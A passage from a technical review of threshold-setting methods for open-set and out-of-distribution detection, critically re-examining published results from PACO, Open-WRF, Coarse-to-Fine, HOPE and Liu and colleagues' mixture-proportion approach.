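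*PACO* (Tang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) avoids the extra training. It receives images one at a time and must assign each to a known class, add it to a group of similar new images, or start a new group. Before the stream begins, PACO compares every labelled image with the known classes twice, once with its true class included and once with that class hidden. Suppose an image has a similarity of 0.80 to its own class and 0.30 and 0.25 to the next two. The gap between the best and second-best match is 0.50 with the true class included and 0.05 with it hidden. PACO chooses the cut-off that best separates the two sets of gaps. To decide when to start a new group, it replays the known classes as a stream of images from new classes. The first image of each class should start a group, and later ones should join it.

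Hiding a class without retraining leaves a network that has already learned to separate that class from the others, so the hidden images may look more distinct than those of a class the network has never seen. A threshold set this way would probably miss more new-class images than the rehearsal suggests.

Tang and colleagues tested the calibration most cleanly by inserting it into two earlier systems without changing their networks. Accuracy on photographs of bird species and car models rose by 0.4 to 2.9 percentage points, and accuracy on the new classes alone rose by 0.3 to 1.3. The full PACO system gained much more on the cars, reaching 49.9% against 34.8% for the better of the two original systems. Most of that lead must come from PACO's other parts. Without its special training objective, which packs each class tightly together, PACO scored only 14.6%.

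Tang and colleagues choose most of their cut-offs by *balanced accuracy*, which gives equal weight to the stand-ins for known and unseen inputs, however many of each will arrive. This suited their tests, where, judging from the dataset sizes, new classes supplied about two thirds of the images in six of the seven streams and a third in the other. They also warn that the calibration becomes less reliable when the labelled set is very small, imbalanced or poorly separated.

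### Mistakes as stand-ins

Every classifier gets some held-out known-class inputs wrong. In *Learning Confidence for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Neural Networks*, DeVries and Taylor (2018) proposed using these mistakes in place of unseen-class inputs and choosing the threshold that best separates the mistakes from correct predictions. This needs no new data or extra training runs. It works if unseen-class inputs score about the same as the mistakes, but many mistakes are inputs that lie between two known classes, and a new class may lie somewhere else.

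Dang, Delmas and colleagues (2024), in *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?*, tested what is in effect this proxy, although they wanted to reject every misclassified input, whatever its origin. They built 24 detectors from three image datasets, two networks and four scores. They then tested each detector on nine threats: three datasets of unseen classes, three kinds of image distortion and three kinds of adversarial attack, meaning small changes designed to cause mistakes. For each combination they chose a threshold using four different sets of labelled images:

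- known-class images only;
- known-class images and examples of the threat in the test;
- known-class images and examples of the eight other threats;
- known-class images and examples of all nine.

Thresholds worked best when they were chosen using both known-class images and examples of the test threat. When those examples were unavailable, using known-class images alone gave a better G-mean (here combining recall with the fraction of correct predictions accepted) than adding the eight other threats. F1 did not differ significantly.

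For example, when one detector faced an adversarial attack, setting the threshold from known-class images alone gave a recall of 91% and a false-alarm rate of 32%, close to the 88% and 29% obtained with examples of the attack. Adding examples of the eight other threats instead gave a recall of 61% and a false-alarm rate of 16%. Dang and colleagues suggest that such a varied collection spreads out the scores of both correct and incorrect predictions, which moves the threshold away from a good position.

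This modestly supports using mistakes as a proxy. The statistical comparison pools all nine threats, only three of which involve unseen classes, and it ranks the four options without measuring how much better one is than another. Judging by the published rates, mistakes also made up about a quarter of the test images in the example above, so precision would be much lower than 49% where mistakes are rare.

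Dang and colleagues' first attempt also shows how the share can affect a threshold unnoticed. When they chose thresholds by F1, 116 of 864 rejected every test image. They attribute this to the very unequal numbers of correct and incorrect predictions in the labelled sets. For instance, if 80% of the predictions in a set are incorrect, rejecting everything gives an F1 of 0.89. They therefore balanced the two groups or used the G-mean, which does not depend on their relative sizes.

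They also tried the customary threshold, which accepts 95% of correct predictions. It scored lower on both F1 and G-mean than thresholds chosen to maximise the G-mean. The F1 result would probably reverse if mistakes were rare, because false alarms would then outnumber correct rejections.

### A separate threshold for each predicted class

*GHOST* (2025) points out that open-set studies usually report performance over all classes together, which hides differences between classes. With a single threshold, those differences make the overall false-alarm rate change with the mix of known classes, as in the earlier example of two research fields.

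To prevent this, a user can group the calibration papers by the field the classifier predicts and set a threshold at the 95th percentile of each group's scores. The overall false-alarm rate then stays near 5% for any mix of the two fields. The groups have to be based on the predicted field because the true field of a new paper is unknown. If the classifier often confuses the fields, each group contains papers from both, and the group's false-alarm rate can still change with the mix.

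Smaller groups also make each threshold less certain. With 2,000 calibration papers and one threshold, the actual false-alarm rate typically differs from 5% by about half a percentage point. Dividing the papers equally among 40 fields leaves 50 in each, and each field's typical error grows to about three points.

Separate thresholds can make recall more uneven. The system compares a paper from a new field with the threshold for whichever known field it resembles most. If that field's own papers have widely spread scores, its threshold is high and the new paper is more likely to pass. Separate thresholds are a sensible choice when the known classes may change in size and each has enough calibration data, but they do not make new classes easier to detect.

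### Data that the classifier has already used

A threshold can also fail because the calibration scores are unrealistically low. DOC, for example, calculates σ from training documents, which a network usually fits better than new ones. Khosla and Gangadharaiah (2022), in *Evaluating the Practical Utility of Confidence-score based Techniques*, measured a similar problem on seven datasets of short texts, mostly requests to customer-service chatbots. They first chose thresholds on the validation texts they had used to tune the classifier, then repeated the experiment with a third of the known-class validation texts set aside only for choosing the threshold.

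The table gives results for two of the datasets, averaged over ten runs. CLINC contains 150 kinds of chatbot request, and the other contains titles of Stack Overflow programming questions. Accuracy is measured over the known classes and the rejected class together. The AUROC values come from the second experiment and are within 0.5 points of those from the first.

| Dataset and score | Test AUROC | Accuracy, reused texts | Accuracy, separate texts |
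|---|---:|---:|---:|
| CLINC, maximum softmax probability | 96.7% | 90.1% | 90.9% |
| CLINC, cosine similarity | 97.4% | 52.3% | 91.8% |
| CLINC, Mahalanobis distance | 97.6% | 83.7% | 92.1% |
| Stack Overflow, maximum softmax probability | 90.5% | 83.1% | 83.4% |
| Stack Overflow, cosine similarity | 92.0% | 39.9% | 84.9% |
| Stack Overflow, Mahalanobis distance | 92.2% | 71.8% | 84.9% |

The last two scores in each group measure how far a text lies from known-class examples. They rank the test texts best, but gave by far the worst decisions with reused validation texts. Khosla and Gangadharaiah attribute this to slight overfitting, which places the validation texts closer to the known classes than new texts would be. The cause for cosine similarity is probably more direct. Cosine similarity compares each text with the validation texts, so a validation text matches itself perfectly, and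 the score's AUROC on the reused texts was 100% on all seven datasets.

So whoever sets the threshold should use inputs that were not used to train or tune the classifier or to build the score. With that precaution, Khosla and Gangadharaiah's thresholds carried over well to test texts from the same collections. But they also used examples of unseen-class texts to choose the thresholds, so this is not quite evidence that known classes alone are enough. They did not test how the thresholds perform as a collection changes over time.

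In their CLINC results, the share of unseen-class requests happened to rise from about 3% in the full validation set to 18% in the test set. For maximum softmax probability with the reused threshold, F1 on the unseen class rose from 61% to 75%, while AUROC rose only from 96.2% to 96.5%. Someone relying on the validation F1 would therefore have underestimated the detector's performance on the test set, and would have overestimated it if the share had fallen.

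### The share that each rule implies

Known-class data is enough to set the false-alarm rate, as long as the scores of known-class inputs do not drift, but not to determine precision or the total loss from errors. Every threshold minimizes that loss for some share π of unseen-class inputs, so a user who chooses one without considering π has in effect guessed its value.

In the two-normal example from the previous section, with equal costs for both kinds of error, the implied guesses are:

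| Rule | Cut-off | Share at which it gives the fewest errors |
|---|---:|---:|
| Highest balanced accuracy | 1.00 | 50% |
| False-alarm rate of 5% | 1.645 | 22% |
| False-alarm rate of 0.27% (DOC's 3σ, if its normal curve were right) | 2.78 | 2.8% |

These shares depend on where the unseen-class scores lie, so the user cannot work them out from known-class data. If those scores averaged 3 instead of 2, the cut-off with a 5% false-alarm rate would be best when 39% of inputs came from unseen classes.

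Precision has an upper limit that depends only on the false-alarm rate and π, the share of inputs that come from unseen classes. Even a detector that caught every unseen-class input would, at a 5% false-alarm rate, have a precision of only 69% when π is 10% and 17% when π is 1%.

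## Does a second classifier trained on a rough guess of the share beat a fixed cut-off?

If every threshold implies a guess about the share of unseen-class inputs, a user might as well state the guess and try to limit the damage when it is wrong. Hoffmann and colleagues tried to do this in 2023 with Open-WRF (open weakly-supervised relevance feedback), which uses the guess to label data automatically, then trains a second classifier on those labels. In tests on six collections of scientific papers, Open-WRF scored higher than a fixed cut-off on four and the same on two. But the cut-off was a very weak baseline, because it rejected every paper in the four collections where Open-WRF scored higher and none in the other two.

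### Graphs and graph neural networks

A *graph* is a set of items, called nodes, and the links between them, called edges. In these collections each node is a paper and each edge is a citation. A graph neural network classifies a paper using the paper's own features, such as its words, together with the features of the papers linked to it. In the most common type, the *graph convolutional network* (GCN), each layer computes

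H′ = σ(Â H W)

Here H has one row of numbers per paper, Â mixes each row with the rows of linked papers, W contains the learned weights, and σ is a simple non-linear function. One layer uses a paper's direct neighbours, and a second layer adds the neighbours of those neighbours.

Mixing helps most when linked papers usually belong to the same class, a property called *homophily*. Papers mostly cite work in their own research area, so homophily is fairly high when the classes are subjects. It is lower when the classes are conferences and journals, because authors cite papers from many venues.

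### How Open-WRF works

The procedure has five steps:

1. Use any detector to give every paper an OOD score.
2. Sort the papers by score.
3. Choose q, the assumed share. Give the highest-scoring fraction q the pseudo-label "unseen" and all the others the pseudo-label "known".
4. Train a two-layer GCN to predict these pseudo-labels.
5. Reject the papers that this second network classifies as unseen.

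Stopping after step 3 would give an ordinary quota. The last two steps could make the result less sensitive to q, because the second network learns from features and citations and does not have to reproduce every pseudo-label.

Suppose 1,000 papers arrive, 100 of them from a new field, and the user sets q to 0.2, twice the true share. The top 200 papers include 90 from the new field and 110 of the 900 from known fields. A quota would reject those 200, with a precision of 45%. Suppose also that the second network can distinguish between fields but not between papers in the same field. It fits the pseudo-labels best by giving each field its majority label. In the new field, 90% of papers are labelled "unseen", so the network rejects all 100. In the known fields, only about 12% are, so it accepts all 900 and classifies every paper correctly despite the error in q.

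The same majority rule can reduce recall when q is too low. With q at 0.04, the top 40 papers might include 35 from the new field. The other 65 new-field papers get the label "known", so the network classifies all 100 as known. Its recall is zero, while a quota would have caught 35% of the new papers.

Hoffmann and colleagues recognise that a small q leaves few papers labelled "unseen", and suggest standard remedies such as weighting the training loss. In this example, giving those papers (1 − q)/q times as much weight would solve the problem. The network would then reject any field in which the fraction labelled "unseen" exceeds q (4% here), including the new field (35%). But if no new field existed, some known field would probably still have an above-average fraction of high scores, and the weighted network would reject that field.

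A real network will fall somewhere between following the majority and copying every label. If it is flexible enough to fit all the pseudo-labels, it reproduces the quota and any error in q. The second network also can't correct a mistake that affects a whole group. If a new field closely resembles a known one and all its papers get low scores, the pseudo-labels train the network to accept them. Citations help little if papers from the new field mostly cite known fields.

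The second classifier's inputs matter a great deal here. The study's introduction describes a linear classifier on the raw OOD scores, but its method section specifies a two-layer GCN, as does the survey *Out-of-Distribution Detection on Graphs* (Cai, Jiang and colleagues, 2025). A linear classifier that received only the score could only choose a cut-off. The pseudo-labels change from "known" to "unseen" at a single point on the score scale, so the classifier would place its cut-off there and again reproduce the quota.

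### The competing rules

Hoffmann and colleagues compared Open-WRF with three other ways of deciding whether to reject a paper. One, the *naive cut*, rejects every paper with a rescaled score above 0.1. Another, gDOC, derives a threshold for each known class from the spread of that class's outputs.

The third comes from *OpenWGL* (Wu, Pan and Zhu, 2021), which sets a threshold using held-out papers from known classes. It averages the top class probability over all these papers, then over the 10% with the highest entropy, meaning those whose probabilities are spread most evenly across the classes. The threshold is halfway between the two averages. If they are 0.90 and 0.50, for example, OpenWGL rejects any paper whose top probability is 0.70 or less, which corresponds to an OOD score of at least 0.30. The high-entropy papers stand in for unseen-class papers. Their share stays at 10% however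 many unseen-class papers arrive, so it is not an estimate of π.

Wu and colleagues tested this rule only as part of a larger system, which also trains its network to be less certain about unlabelled papers. Their results on Cora, a collection of machine-learning papers, still illustrate the problem with a fixed cut. They compared, among others, a GCN with a fixed probability threshold of 0.5 and a GCN with thresholds from DOC, the method that gDOC extends. The figures are accuracy over the known classes and the rejected class together:

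| Method | One unseen class | Three unseen classes |
|---|---:|---:|
| GCN, fixed threshold of 0.5 | 78.2% | 59.3% |
| GCN, DOC's thresholds | 75.3% | 72.9% |
| OpenWGL with a GCN | 83.3% | 77.5% |

The fixed threshold does better than DOC's with one unseen class but clearly worse with three. Wu and colleagues conclude that the right threshold depends on the dataset and the ratio of unseen-class papers, although their own rule does not use that ratio.

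For what they call a fair comparison, Hoffmann and colleagues set each method's main parameter to 0.1, but these parameters are different quantities. For the naive cut, 0.1 is a position on the score scale; for gDOC, it is the lowest allowed class threshold; and for Open-WRF, it is a share of papers. Lowering the minimum from DOC's usual 0.5 to 0.1 also makes gDOC less strict wherever the minimum applies.

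It is unclear how they applied OpenWGL. They report using "a fixed threshold" of 0.1 for it, even though its rule calculates the threshold from data. Its results are identical to the naive cut's on all six collections, and on four of them it rejected every paper. That would be surprising for a threshold below the average confidence of known-class papers, unless the test papers scored very differently from the papers used to set it. The comparison may therefore not have tested the averaging rule.

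### Six collections and one assumed share

Three of the collections are static, meaning the experiment ignores publication dates. Hoffmann and colleagues hid each class in turn, trained on 60% of the papers and tested on 20%. The hidden class appeared only in the test. They averaged the results over the hidden classes.

The other three are the collections of venues and preprints that grow over time. For each, the researchers trained on all papers up to a given year, tested on the next year's papers, then moved forward a year and repeated the process. They used the first test year to tune the detectors, so they chose starting years that ensured it contained a new class.

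| Collection | Papers | Classes | Unseen classes | Homophily |
|---|---:|---:|---|---:|
| Cora | 2,708 | 7 | Each in turn | 0.77 |
| CiteSeer | 3,327 | 6 | Each in turn | 0.63 |
| PubMed | 19,717 | 3 | Each in turn | 0.66 |
| dblp-easy | 45,407 | 12 | 4 over time | 0.25 |
| dblp-hard | 198,675 | 73 | 23 over time | 0.19 |
| OGB-arXiv | 169,343 | 40 | 21 over time | 0.41 |

The homophily measure runs from 0 to 1 and corrects for the number and size of the classes. For the last three collections, it is an average over the years.

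The true share varied a lot while q stayed at 0.1. Judging by the class sizes that Wu and colleagues list, the hidden class made up 7–30% of Cora, 8–21% of CiteSeer, and 21–40% of PubMed. The share was much lower in the growing collections. All 40 subject areas in OGB-arXiv had appeared by 2007, when the collection contained about 3% of its eventual papers, so the true share was zero in every later year.

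For each collection, the researchers tested the threshold rules on the combination of network and detector with the highest AUROC. That AUROC was 98% on Cora and 96% on both CiteSeer and PubMed, but only 68% on dblp-easy, 67% on OGB-arXiv and 59% on dblp-hard. No threshold can separate seen from unseen classes well on dblp-hard, because the detector ranks its inputs so poorly.

These are the published micro F1 scores for the decision to accept or reject:

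| Collection | Naive cut and OpenWGL (same score) | gDOC | Open-WRF |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Cora | 0.143 | 0.466 | 0.717 |
| CiteSeer | 0.167 | 0.460 | 0.731 |
| PubMed | 0.333 | 0.413 | 0.451 |
| dblp-hard | 0.017 | 0.491 | 0.495 |
| dblp-easy | 0.984 | 0.984 | 0.984 |
| OGB-arXiv | 0.982 | 0.982 | 0.982 |

Open-WRF looks far better than the naive cut on Cora, CiteSeer and dblp-hard. Its lead over gDOC is large on Cora and CiteSeer and small on PubMed. On dblp-hard, the gap between the two methods is only 0.004, which means little without a measure of how much the scores vary between runs.

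### What the published scores imply

These micro F1 scores are also accuracies, so we can infer from them how the rules behaved. The naive cut scored 1/7, 1/6 and 1/3 on the static collections. When each class is hidden in turn, the hidden shares add up to 1, so their average is 1 divided by the number of classes. A rule that rejects every paper gets exactly this average score.

The score of 0.017 on dblp-hard fits the same explanation, since papers from new venues make up 1.7% of an average test year. The scores of 0.984 on dblp-easy and 0.982 on OGB-arXiv come from accepting every paper. Hoffmann and colleagues report that the naive cut and OpenWGL put all the papers in a collection on the same side of the threshold, and that Open-WRF and gDOC did the same on the two tied collections.

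The naive cut failed on Cora because every paper scored above 0.1 and the cut was too low. Misjudging the share of new papers did not cause the failure. The detector ranked the papers almost perfectly, so a higher cut on the same scores would have worked much better.

Two even simpler rules provide a more demanding comparison. One is to reject nothing, which gives an accuracy of 1 − π. The other is a plain quota that rejects the top 10% of the test papers. At worst, all the papers it rejects come from known classes and it misses every unseen-class paper, so its accuracy is at least 1 − q − π. The following table is a calculation from the published scores:

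| Collection | Average true share | Open-WRF | Reject nothing | Worst possible 10% quota | Highest possible precision of Open-WRF |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Cora | 14.3% | 0.717 | 0.857 | 0.757 | 34% |
| CiteSeer | 16.7% | 0.731 | 0.833 | 0.733 | 38% |
| PubMed | 33.3% | 0.451 | 0.667 | 0.567 | 38% |
| dblp-hard | 1.7% | 0.495 | 0.983 | 0.883 | 3% |

Rejecting nothing beats Open-WRF on all four collections. The quota would also beat it, even with a useless ranking, though only by a tiny margin on CiteSeer. The quota was not among the baselines, but it is the obvious one to include because it uses the same scores and the same guess, and differs only in omitting the second network.

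The quota would do much better than its worst case with a good ranking. Given the class sizes, the quota's average accuracy on Cora would be between 0.757 and 0.942, and an AUROC of 98% should put it near the upper end.

A score below the quota's minimum also means that Open-WRF rejected more than q, the assumed share of unseen-class papers, which was 10% for all three datasets. On average it must have rejected at least 14% of the papers in Cora, 22% in PubMed and 49% in dblp-hard. The dblp-hard score is an average over years, so the second network may have rejected nearly everything in some years and very little in others.

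The last column of the table assumes that Open-WRF rejected every unseen-class paper, which gives the highest precision it could have had. Even then, about two thirds of the papers it rejected on Cora came from known classes. On PubMed its precision was at most 38%, and picking papers at random would have given 33%.

Rejecting nothing never finds a new class, though, and Open-WRF may have found many new-class papers. The study does not report recall or the false-alarm rate. On Cora, an accuracy of 0.717 could mean catching every hidden-class paper while rejecting 33% of the known-class papers, or catching none while rejecting 16%. Open-WRF may still be useful, but its lead over the naive cut is not evidence that it is.

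The many false alarms may be partly due to which papers are sorted in step 2. Hoffmann and colleagues tried sorting only training papers and also tried including test papers, but they don't specify which version they used for the main results. All the training papers come from known classes. If Open-WRF sorts only those, the "unseen" pseudo-labels all go to unusual papers from known classes, and the second network learns to reject papers like them. In that version, q is roughly a target false-alarm rate, not an estimate of the unseen share.

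On the two tied collections, by contrast, the second network rejected no papers, even though its pseudo-labels marked 10% of them as unseen. This is expected under the majority rule if those papers are scattered among the known classes. New-class papers made up less than 2% of an average test year, so accepting everything gave high accuracy but a recall of zero.

### Varying the guess

Hoffmann and colleagues also varied q and the naive cut on the three static collections to test whether each method tolerates wrong guesses. This time they measured macro F1, which is harder to inflate by accepting every input. Doing so on Cora would score only about 0.46.

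They used a GCN with a detector called ODIN, which changes the maximum softmax probability in two ways. It makes small changes to the input, which tend to raise the top probability more for known-class inputs than for others. It also divides the network's outputs by a number T, the temperature, before applying softmax. They tried temperatures from 1 to 1,000. Without the input changes, a temperature of 1,000 would turn the scores of 0.06 and 0.49 from the three-field example at the start into 0.6659 and 0.6665. The order is the same, but a cut-off of 0.1 would now reject both papers.

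Open-WRF scored higher than the naive cut with the same number at almost every setting, and its score fell more slowly as that number increased. But the naive cut achieved the highest scores. On CiteSeer, for example, a cut at 0.2, which is an oracle threshold, beat both versions of Open-WRF at every value of q.

Comparing the two methods at the same number is not very meaningful, because the naive cut depends on the score scale. Rescaling the scores without changing their order leaves Open-WRF's pseudo-labels unchanged, but it can widen or narrow the range of good naive cuts. If that range ran from 0.1 to 0.3, squaring the scores would more than halve its width. Open-WRF's slow decline is easier to interpret because q is a share. It suggests that the method tolerates wrong guesses on these three collections. Measuring how much of that tolerance comes from the second network would require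 also plotting a plain quota at each value of q.

Open-WRF can do better than the best single cut-off on the scores, because it trains a second network on features and citations and so can accept a high-scoring paper while rejecting a lower-scoring one. In the example with 1,000 papers, no single cut-off separates the new field from the known fields, yet the second network classifies every paper correctly. Hoffmann and colleagues describe the best naive cut-off as an upper bound on Open-WRF's performance, and say more generally that the quality of the scores limits any method for choosing a threshold. That is true of methods that only choose a cut-off on those scores, but not of Open-WRF. The best cut-off did beat Open-WRF in their experiment, but it need not in others.

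They argue that Open-WRF is practical because a share is easier to estimate than a raw threshold, and a moderately wrong estimate does limited harm. They consider their setting of 0.1 realistic because it was a poor choice, as real estimates often will be. The first point is sound, but it supports a quota equally well. The sweep over q gives some support for the second point, but the main results, where Open-WRF did worse than the quota's minimum, give none.

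A user who would otherwise pick a cut-off of 0.1 without knowing the score scale would probably be better off with Open-WRF, but the study gives no reason to prefer it to rejecting the top q of the papers.

### Later graph methods

Researchers have since moved to other designs, several of which still use a cut-off. *POWN* (Hoffmann, Galke and Scherp, 2024) sorts new papers into several new classes instead of rejecting them all together. It finds likely new papers by comparing each unlabelled paper with a learned prototype of every known class. The similarity threshold is set so that, for example, 90% of the labelled papers score above it. This threshold is a quantile of known-class scores, so it requires no guess about the unseen share. However, the user must supply or estimate the number of classes.

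In *When LLMs Meet Open-World Graph Learning*, Wen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) use a language model to name the new classes but still identify papers from those classes with a confidence threshold. They report recall (which they call coverage) and precision for unseen-class nodes, both of which are missing from the comparison of Open-WRF.

Ma, Ma and colleagues (2025) come closest to the idea behind Open-WRF in *Coarse-to-Fine Open-Set Graph Node Classification with Large Language Models*, because they also train a second network on automatic labels. The language model GPT-4o produces these labels by judging whether a paper's text fits any class on a list of known classes. They keep the "unseen" judgements that meet a confidence cut-off of 0.7. They then use the graph to remove some likely mistakes, add artificial examples, and train a GCN with one output per known class and one for everything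 new.

This design avoids the failure that a low q causes in Open-WRF. The GCN learns the known classes from papers with true labels, and Coarse-to-Fine does not train it on test papers that GPT-4o did not flag. If GPT-4o misses many unseen-class papers, the GCN is therefore not taught that they belong to known classes. On Cora, GPT-4o alone recognised 58% of the unseen-class papers, while a GCN trained on its labels, without the cleaning or the artificial examples, recognised 94.5%. The figures were 48% and 73% on CiteSeer, and 57% and 88% on DBLP. These results are much better evidence that a second network can improve on imperfect labels than the 2023 results are.

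Coarse-to-Fine does not require q, but in addition to the 0.7 cut-off, the user must choose between two versions of the instructions to GPT-4o. One is for known classes that cover a small part of their broader subject, and the other is for known classes that cover most of it. Choosing between them requires a rough judgement about how much lies outside the known classes.

Ma and colleagues also tested with two and with three hidden classes. The unseen share, π, can be calculated from their results, although they don't present this as a test of it. A network that never rejects gets every unseen-class paper wrong, so its overall accuracy is its known-class accuracy times 1 − π. The table shows overall accuracy for Coarse-to-Fine and for the better of two GCNs with a fixed threshold chosen from nine values between 0.1 and 0.9. WikiCS is a collection of Wikipedia articles on computer science.

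| Collection | Hidden classes | True share (calculated) | Fixed threshold | Coarse-to-Fine |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Cora | 2 | 30% | 78.2% | 90.0% |
| Cora | 3 | 50% | 67.7% | 87.6% |
| CiteSeer | 2 | 49% | 71.4% | 77.2% |
| CiteSeer | 3 | 70% | 75.4% | 84.3% |
| WikiCS | 2 | 28% | 57.7% | 80.4% |
| WikiCS | 3 | 38% | 61.0% | 81.0% |

Coarse-to-Fine scores higher than the fixed threshold in every row. Hiding the third class lowers its score on Cora by 2.4 points, compared with about 10 for the fixed threshold, but both methods improve on the other two collections. Hiding another class also changes which papers are new and how many classes the network must learn, so the share is only one possible cause of these changes. Coarse-to-Fine also uses subject information from GPT-4o, which the fixed-threshold networks lack.

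Dai, Tan and colleagues (2026) remove the cut-off in *HOPE*. With K known classes, their network has K + 1 outputs, and it rejects a node when the last output is the largest. They have no real examples to train that output, so they create artificial ones. In the network's internal representation, they start at the centre of a known class and move towards linked nodes from other classes, often past them. The artificial examples are meant to lie where unseen-class nodes would be in graphs with low homophily.

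The user of HOPE still has to choose how much weight the artificial examples get in training and how far the extra output must stay below the others for known-class nodes. Both settings affect how readily the network rejects nodes. When Dai and colleagues removed the requirement that the extra output stay below the others, the network rejected almost every node.

On two of the three graphs in that experiment, Wisconsin and Squirrel, the published accuracy and macro F1 are exactly what rejecting every node would give. Unseen-class nodes therefore made up 17% of the test nodes in Wisconsin and 55.5% in Squirrel. The complete method reached 59.3% accuracy on Wisconsin but only 39.0% on Squirrel, where rejecting every node would give 55.5%.

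Dai and colleagues also increased the number of unseen classes from one to eight on a graph with 18 classes, and HOPE outperformed the other methods at every step. They plotted the results against the number of unseen classes, not the share of nodes, and used a single random seed throughout.

New classes were common in most of these tests. The lowest share that can be calculated from the Coarse-to-Fine and HOPE results is about 15%, while the share in the collections that grow over time is less than 2% in an average year. Cai and colleagues test a 10% share in a benchmark of artificial graphs and report average precision separately for each share. But their main comparisons use 50%, and Open-WRF is not among the six graph detectors they evaluate.

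## Can the share of new-class inputs be estimated from unlabelled data?

Open-WRF relies on a guess about π, the share of new-class inputs, although the incoming papers contain some evidence about it. When a new field appears, the scores of incoming papers stop matching those of a calibration set, and the mismatch grows with π. Statisticians call estimating π from this mismatch *mixture proportion estimation*. It can work well when new-class inputs are common and some inputs could only have come from known classes. But unlabelled data usually can't show whether the second condition holds, and most tests of these methods have used shares of 10% or more.

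### From a share to a threshold

Suppose for now that someone knows π. Let F₀(s) be the fraction of known-class inputs that score s or less, F₁(s) the same fraction for unseen-class inputs, and F(s) the fraction for all incoming inputs. Since the incoming inputs are a mixture of the two groups,

F(s) = (1 − π) · F₀(s) + π · F₁(s)

A calibration set gives an estimate of F₀, and the unlabelled incoming inputs give an estimate of F. That leaves only F₁, so we can solve for it:

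F₁(s) = [F(s) − (1 − π) · F₀(s)] / π

F₁(s) is the miss rate of a cut-off at s, so the formula gives the recall of every cut-off without any labelled examples from new classes.

Liu and colleagues built an algorithm on this identity, which they first published in *Open Category Detection with PAC Guarantees* (2018) and extended in 2022. The user chooses a target miss rate m, such as 5%. The algorithm computes F₁ at every observed score and returns the highest cut-off at which F₁ is at most m, because a higher cut-off gives fewer false alarms. (Both papers write α for the share and q for the target miss rate.)

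Take the two normal curves from earlier, with means of 0 and 2, a share of 10%, and 10,000 papers in each sample. Apart from random variation, the counts would be:

| Cut-off | Calibration papers at or below it | Known-field papers expected among incoming ones (90% of that) | Incoming papers at or below it | Difference (new-field papers) | Miss rate |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 5,000 | 4,500 | 4,523 | 23 | 2.3% |
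| 0.355 | 6,387 | 5,748 | 5,798 | 50 | 5.0% |
| 0.72 | 7,642 | 6,878 | 6,978 | 100 | 10.0% |

For a recall of 95%, the algorithm sets the cut-off at 0.355, which also rejects 36% of known-field papers. The algorithm controls only recall, and the false-alarm rate depends on how well the detector separates the groups. When Liu and colleagues aimed for 95% recall on six tabular datasets, false-alarm rates ranged from less than 0.1% to 85%. They also tested photographs from 200 known and 800 unseen classes, scored by maximum softmax probability. With a 10% share of new-class inputs, recall was 91% and the false-alarm rate was 64%.

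### How many inputs the guarantee needs

The calculation finds a small number by subtracting one large number from another. In the table, the algorithm has to detect a difference of 50 papers at the chosen cut-off, but random variation in that difference is typically about 65 papers. With these samples, the estimated miss rate at 0.355 could easily be 0% or 11%.

Liu and colleagues prove how much data is enough. If each sample contains n inputs and

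n > ½ · ln[2 / (1 − √(1 − δ))] · (1/ε)² · [(2 − π) / π]²

then, with probability at least 1 − δ, the true miss rate is no more than m + ε. The proof starts from the error in the two estimated curves. If neither is wrong by more than e at any score, the estimate of F₁ is wrong by at most

e/π + e · (1 − π)/π = e · (2 − π)/π

By a standard inequality, the probability that a sample of n inputs gives an error above e is at most 2 · exp(−2ne²). Setting the error in F₁ equal to ε and solving for n gives the theorem.

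For recall within 5 points of the target at 95% confidence, ε and δ are both 0.05, and the required sizes are:

| True share | Inputs needed in each sample |
|---:|---:|
| 50% | 7,900 |
| 10% | 315,000 |
| 1% | 35 million |

When the share falls tenfold, the required sample size grows about a hundredfold. At the average share of 1.7% in dblp-hard, the larger collection of publication venues, the theorem would require about 12 million papers in each sample, 60 times as many as the whole collection contains.

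In practice the algorithm needs much less data than this. Liu and colleagues tested it on artificial data with nine features, some of which had higher values in unseen-class inputs. They aimed for 95% recall and ran each setting 100 times. At a 10% share, average recall was 90.6% with 100 inputs per sample, 93.4% with 1,000 and 95.1% with 10,000. With 10,000 inputs, 95 of the 100 runs reached a level of recall that the theorem would guarantee only with about 860,000. At a 1% share, average recall was 71.0%, 88.4% and 91.8% for the same sample sizes, below the target even with 10,000 inputs.

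The estimate of F₁ is a difference between two noisy curves, so it can fall below zero or decrease as the score rises, which a real distribution can't do. Liu and colleagues tried smoothing out these irregularities before choosing the cut-off, but at a 10% share with 10,000 inputs, this raised the average false-alarm rate from 2.7% to 19.2%.

Someone who can choose where to collect data can do better by enriching the unlabelled sample with new-class inputs, as Liu and colleagues suggest, because the cut-off remains valid when only the share changes. For example, a librarian could set the cut-off using papers from a workshop that attracts work in new fields, provided that its new-field papers resemble those in the main stream and its known-field papers resemble the calibration papers.

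### What a wrong share does

If the user enters an assumed share q in place of π, the formula for F₁ returns

[(q − π) · F₀(s) + π · F₁(s)] / q

When q is too high, this estimate is a weighted average of the known-class and unseen-class curves. Known-class inputs usually score lower, so the average is at least as high as F₁ at every score. The algorithm then overestimates the miss rate and chooses a lower cut-off than necessary, which can only raise recall. This is why Liu and colleagues' guarantee still holds if the user knows only an upper bound on π. In that case, the guarantee requires that known-class inputs be at least as likely as incoming inputs to score below any cut-off, which should be true of any reasonable detector.

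When q is too low, the weight on F₀ becomes negative. The algorithm then underestimates the miss rate, places the cut-off too high and loses the guarantee. With the two normal curves, a true share of 10%, a target recall of 95% and unlimited data, the results are:

| Assumed share | Cut-off | Recall | False-alarm rate |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 8% | 1.22 | 78% | 11% |
| 9% | 0.85 | 87% | 20% |
| 10% (correct) | 0.355 | 95% | 36% |
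| 11% | −0.21 | 98.7% | 58% |
| 12% | −0.59 | 99.5% | 72% |

Overestimating the share by two percentage points doubles the false-alarm rate and adds less than five points of recall. Liu and colleagues found similar effects on their six tabular datasets when they overstated the share by 0.2 to 1 point. Recall rose by 0.1 to 4.7 points, while the false-alarm rate rose by 0 to 24.6 points. On the Shuttle dataset, using 10.8% instead of the true 10% raised the false-alarm rate from 0.2% to 17.4%. When the true share was 40%, using 40.8% left the false-alarm rate at 0.1%.

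So the algorithm needs a much more accurate estimate of the share, π, than is needed to choose a fixed cut-off that minimises errors. In the earlier example, knowing π to within a factor of ten was enough to choose that cut-off. The algorithm needs more accuracy because it must reach a particular recall, which requires estimating a small part of the unseen-class distribution.

### Why a larger share always fits

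Without further assumptions, no amount of unlabelled data can reveal π. The proof uses the weighted average above. For any q greater than π, that average is itself a legitimate distribution. Call it F₁′. Mixing it with the known-class distribution at the share q gives

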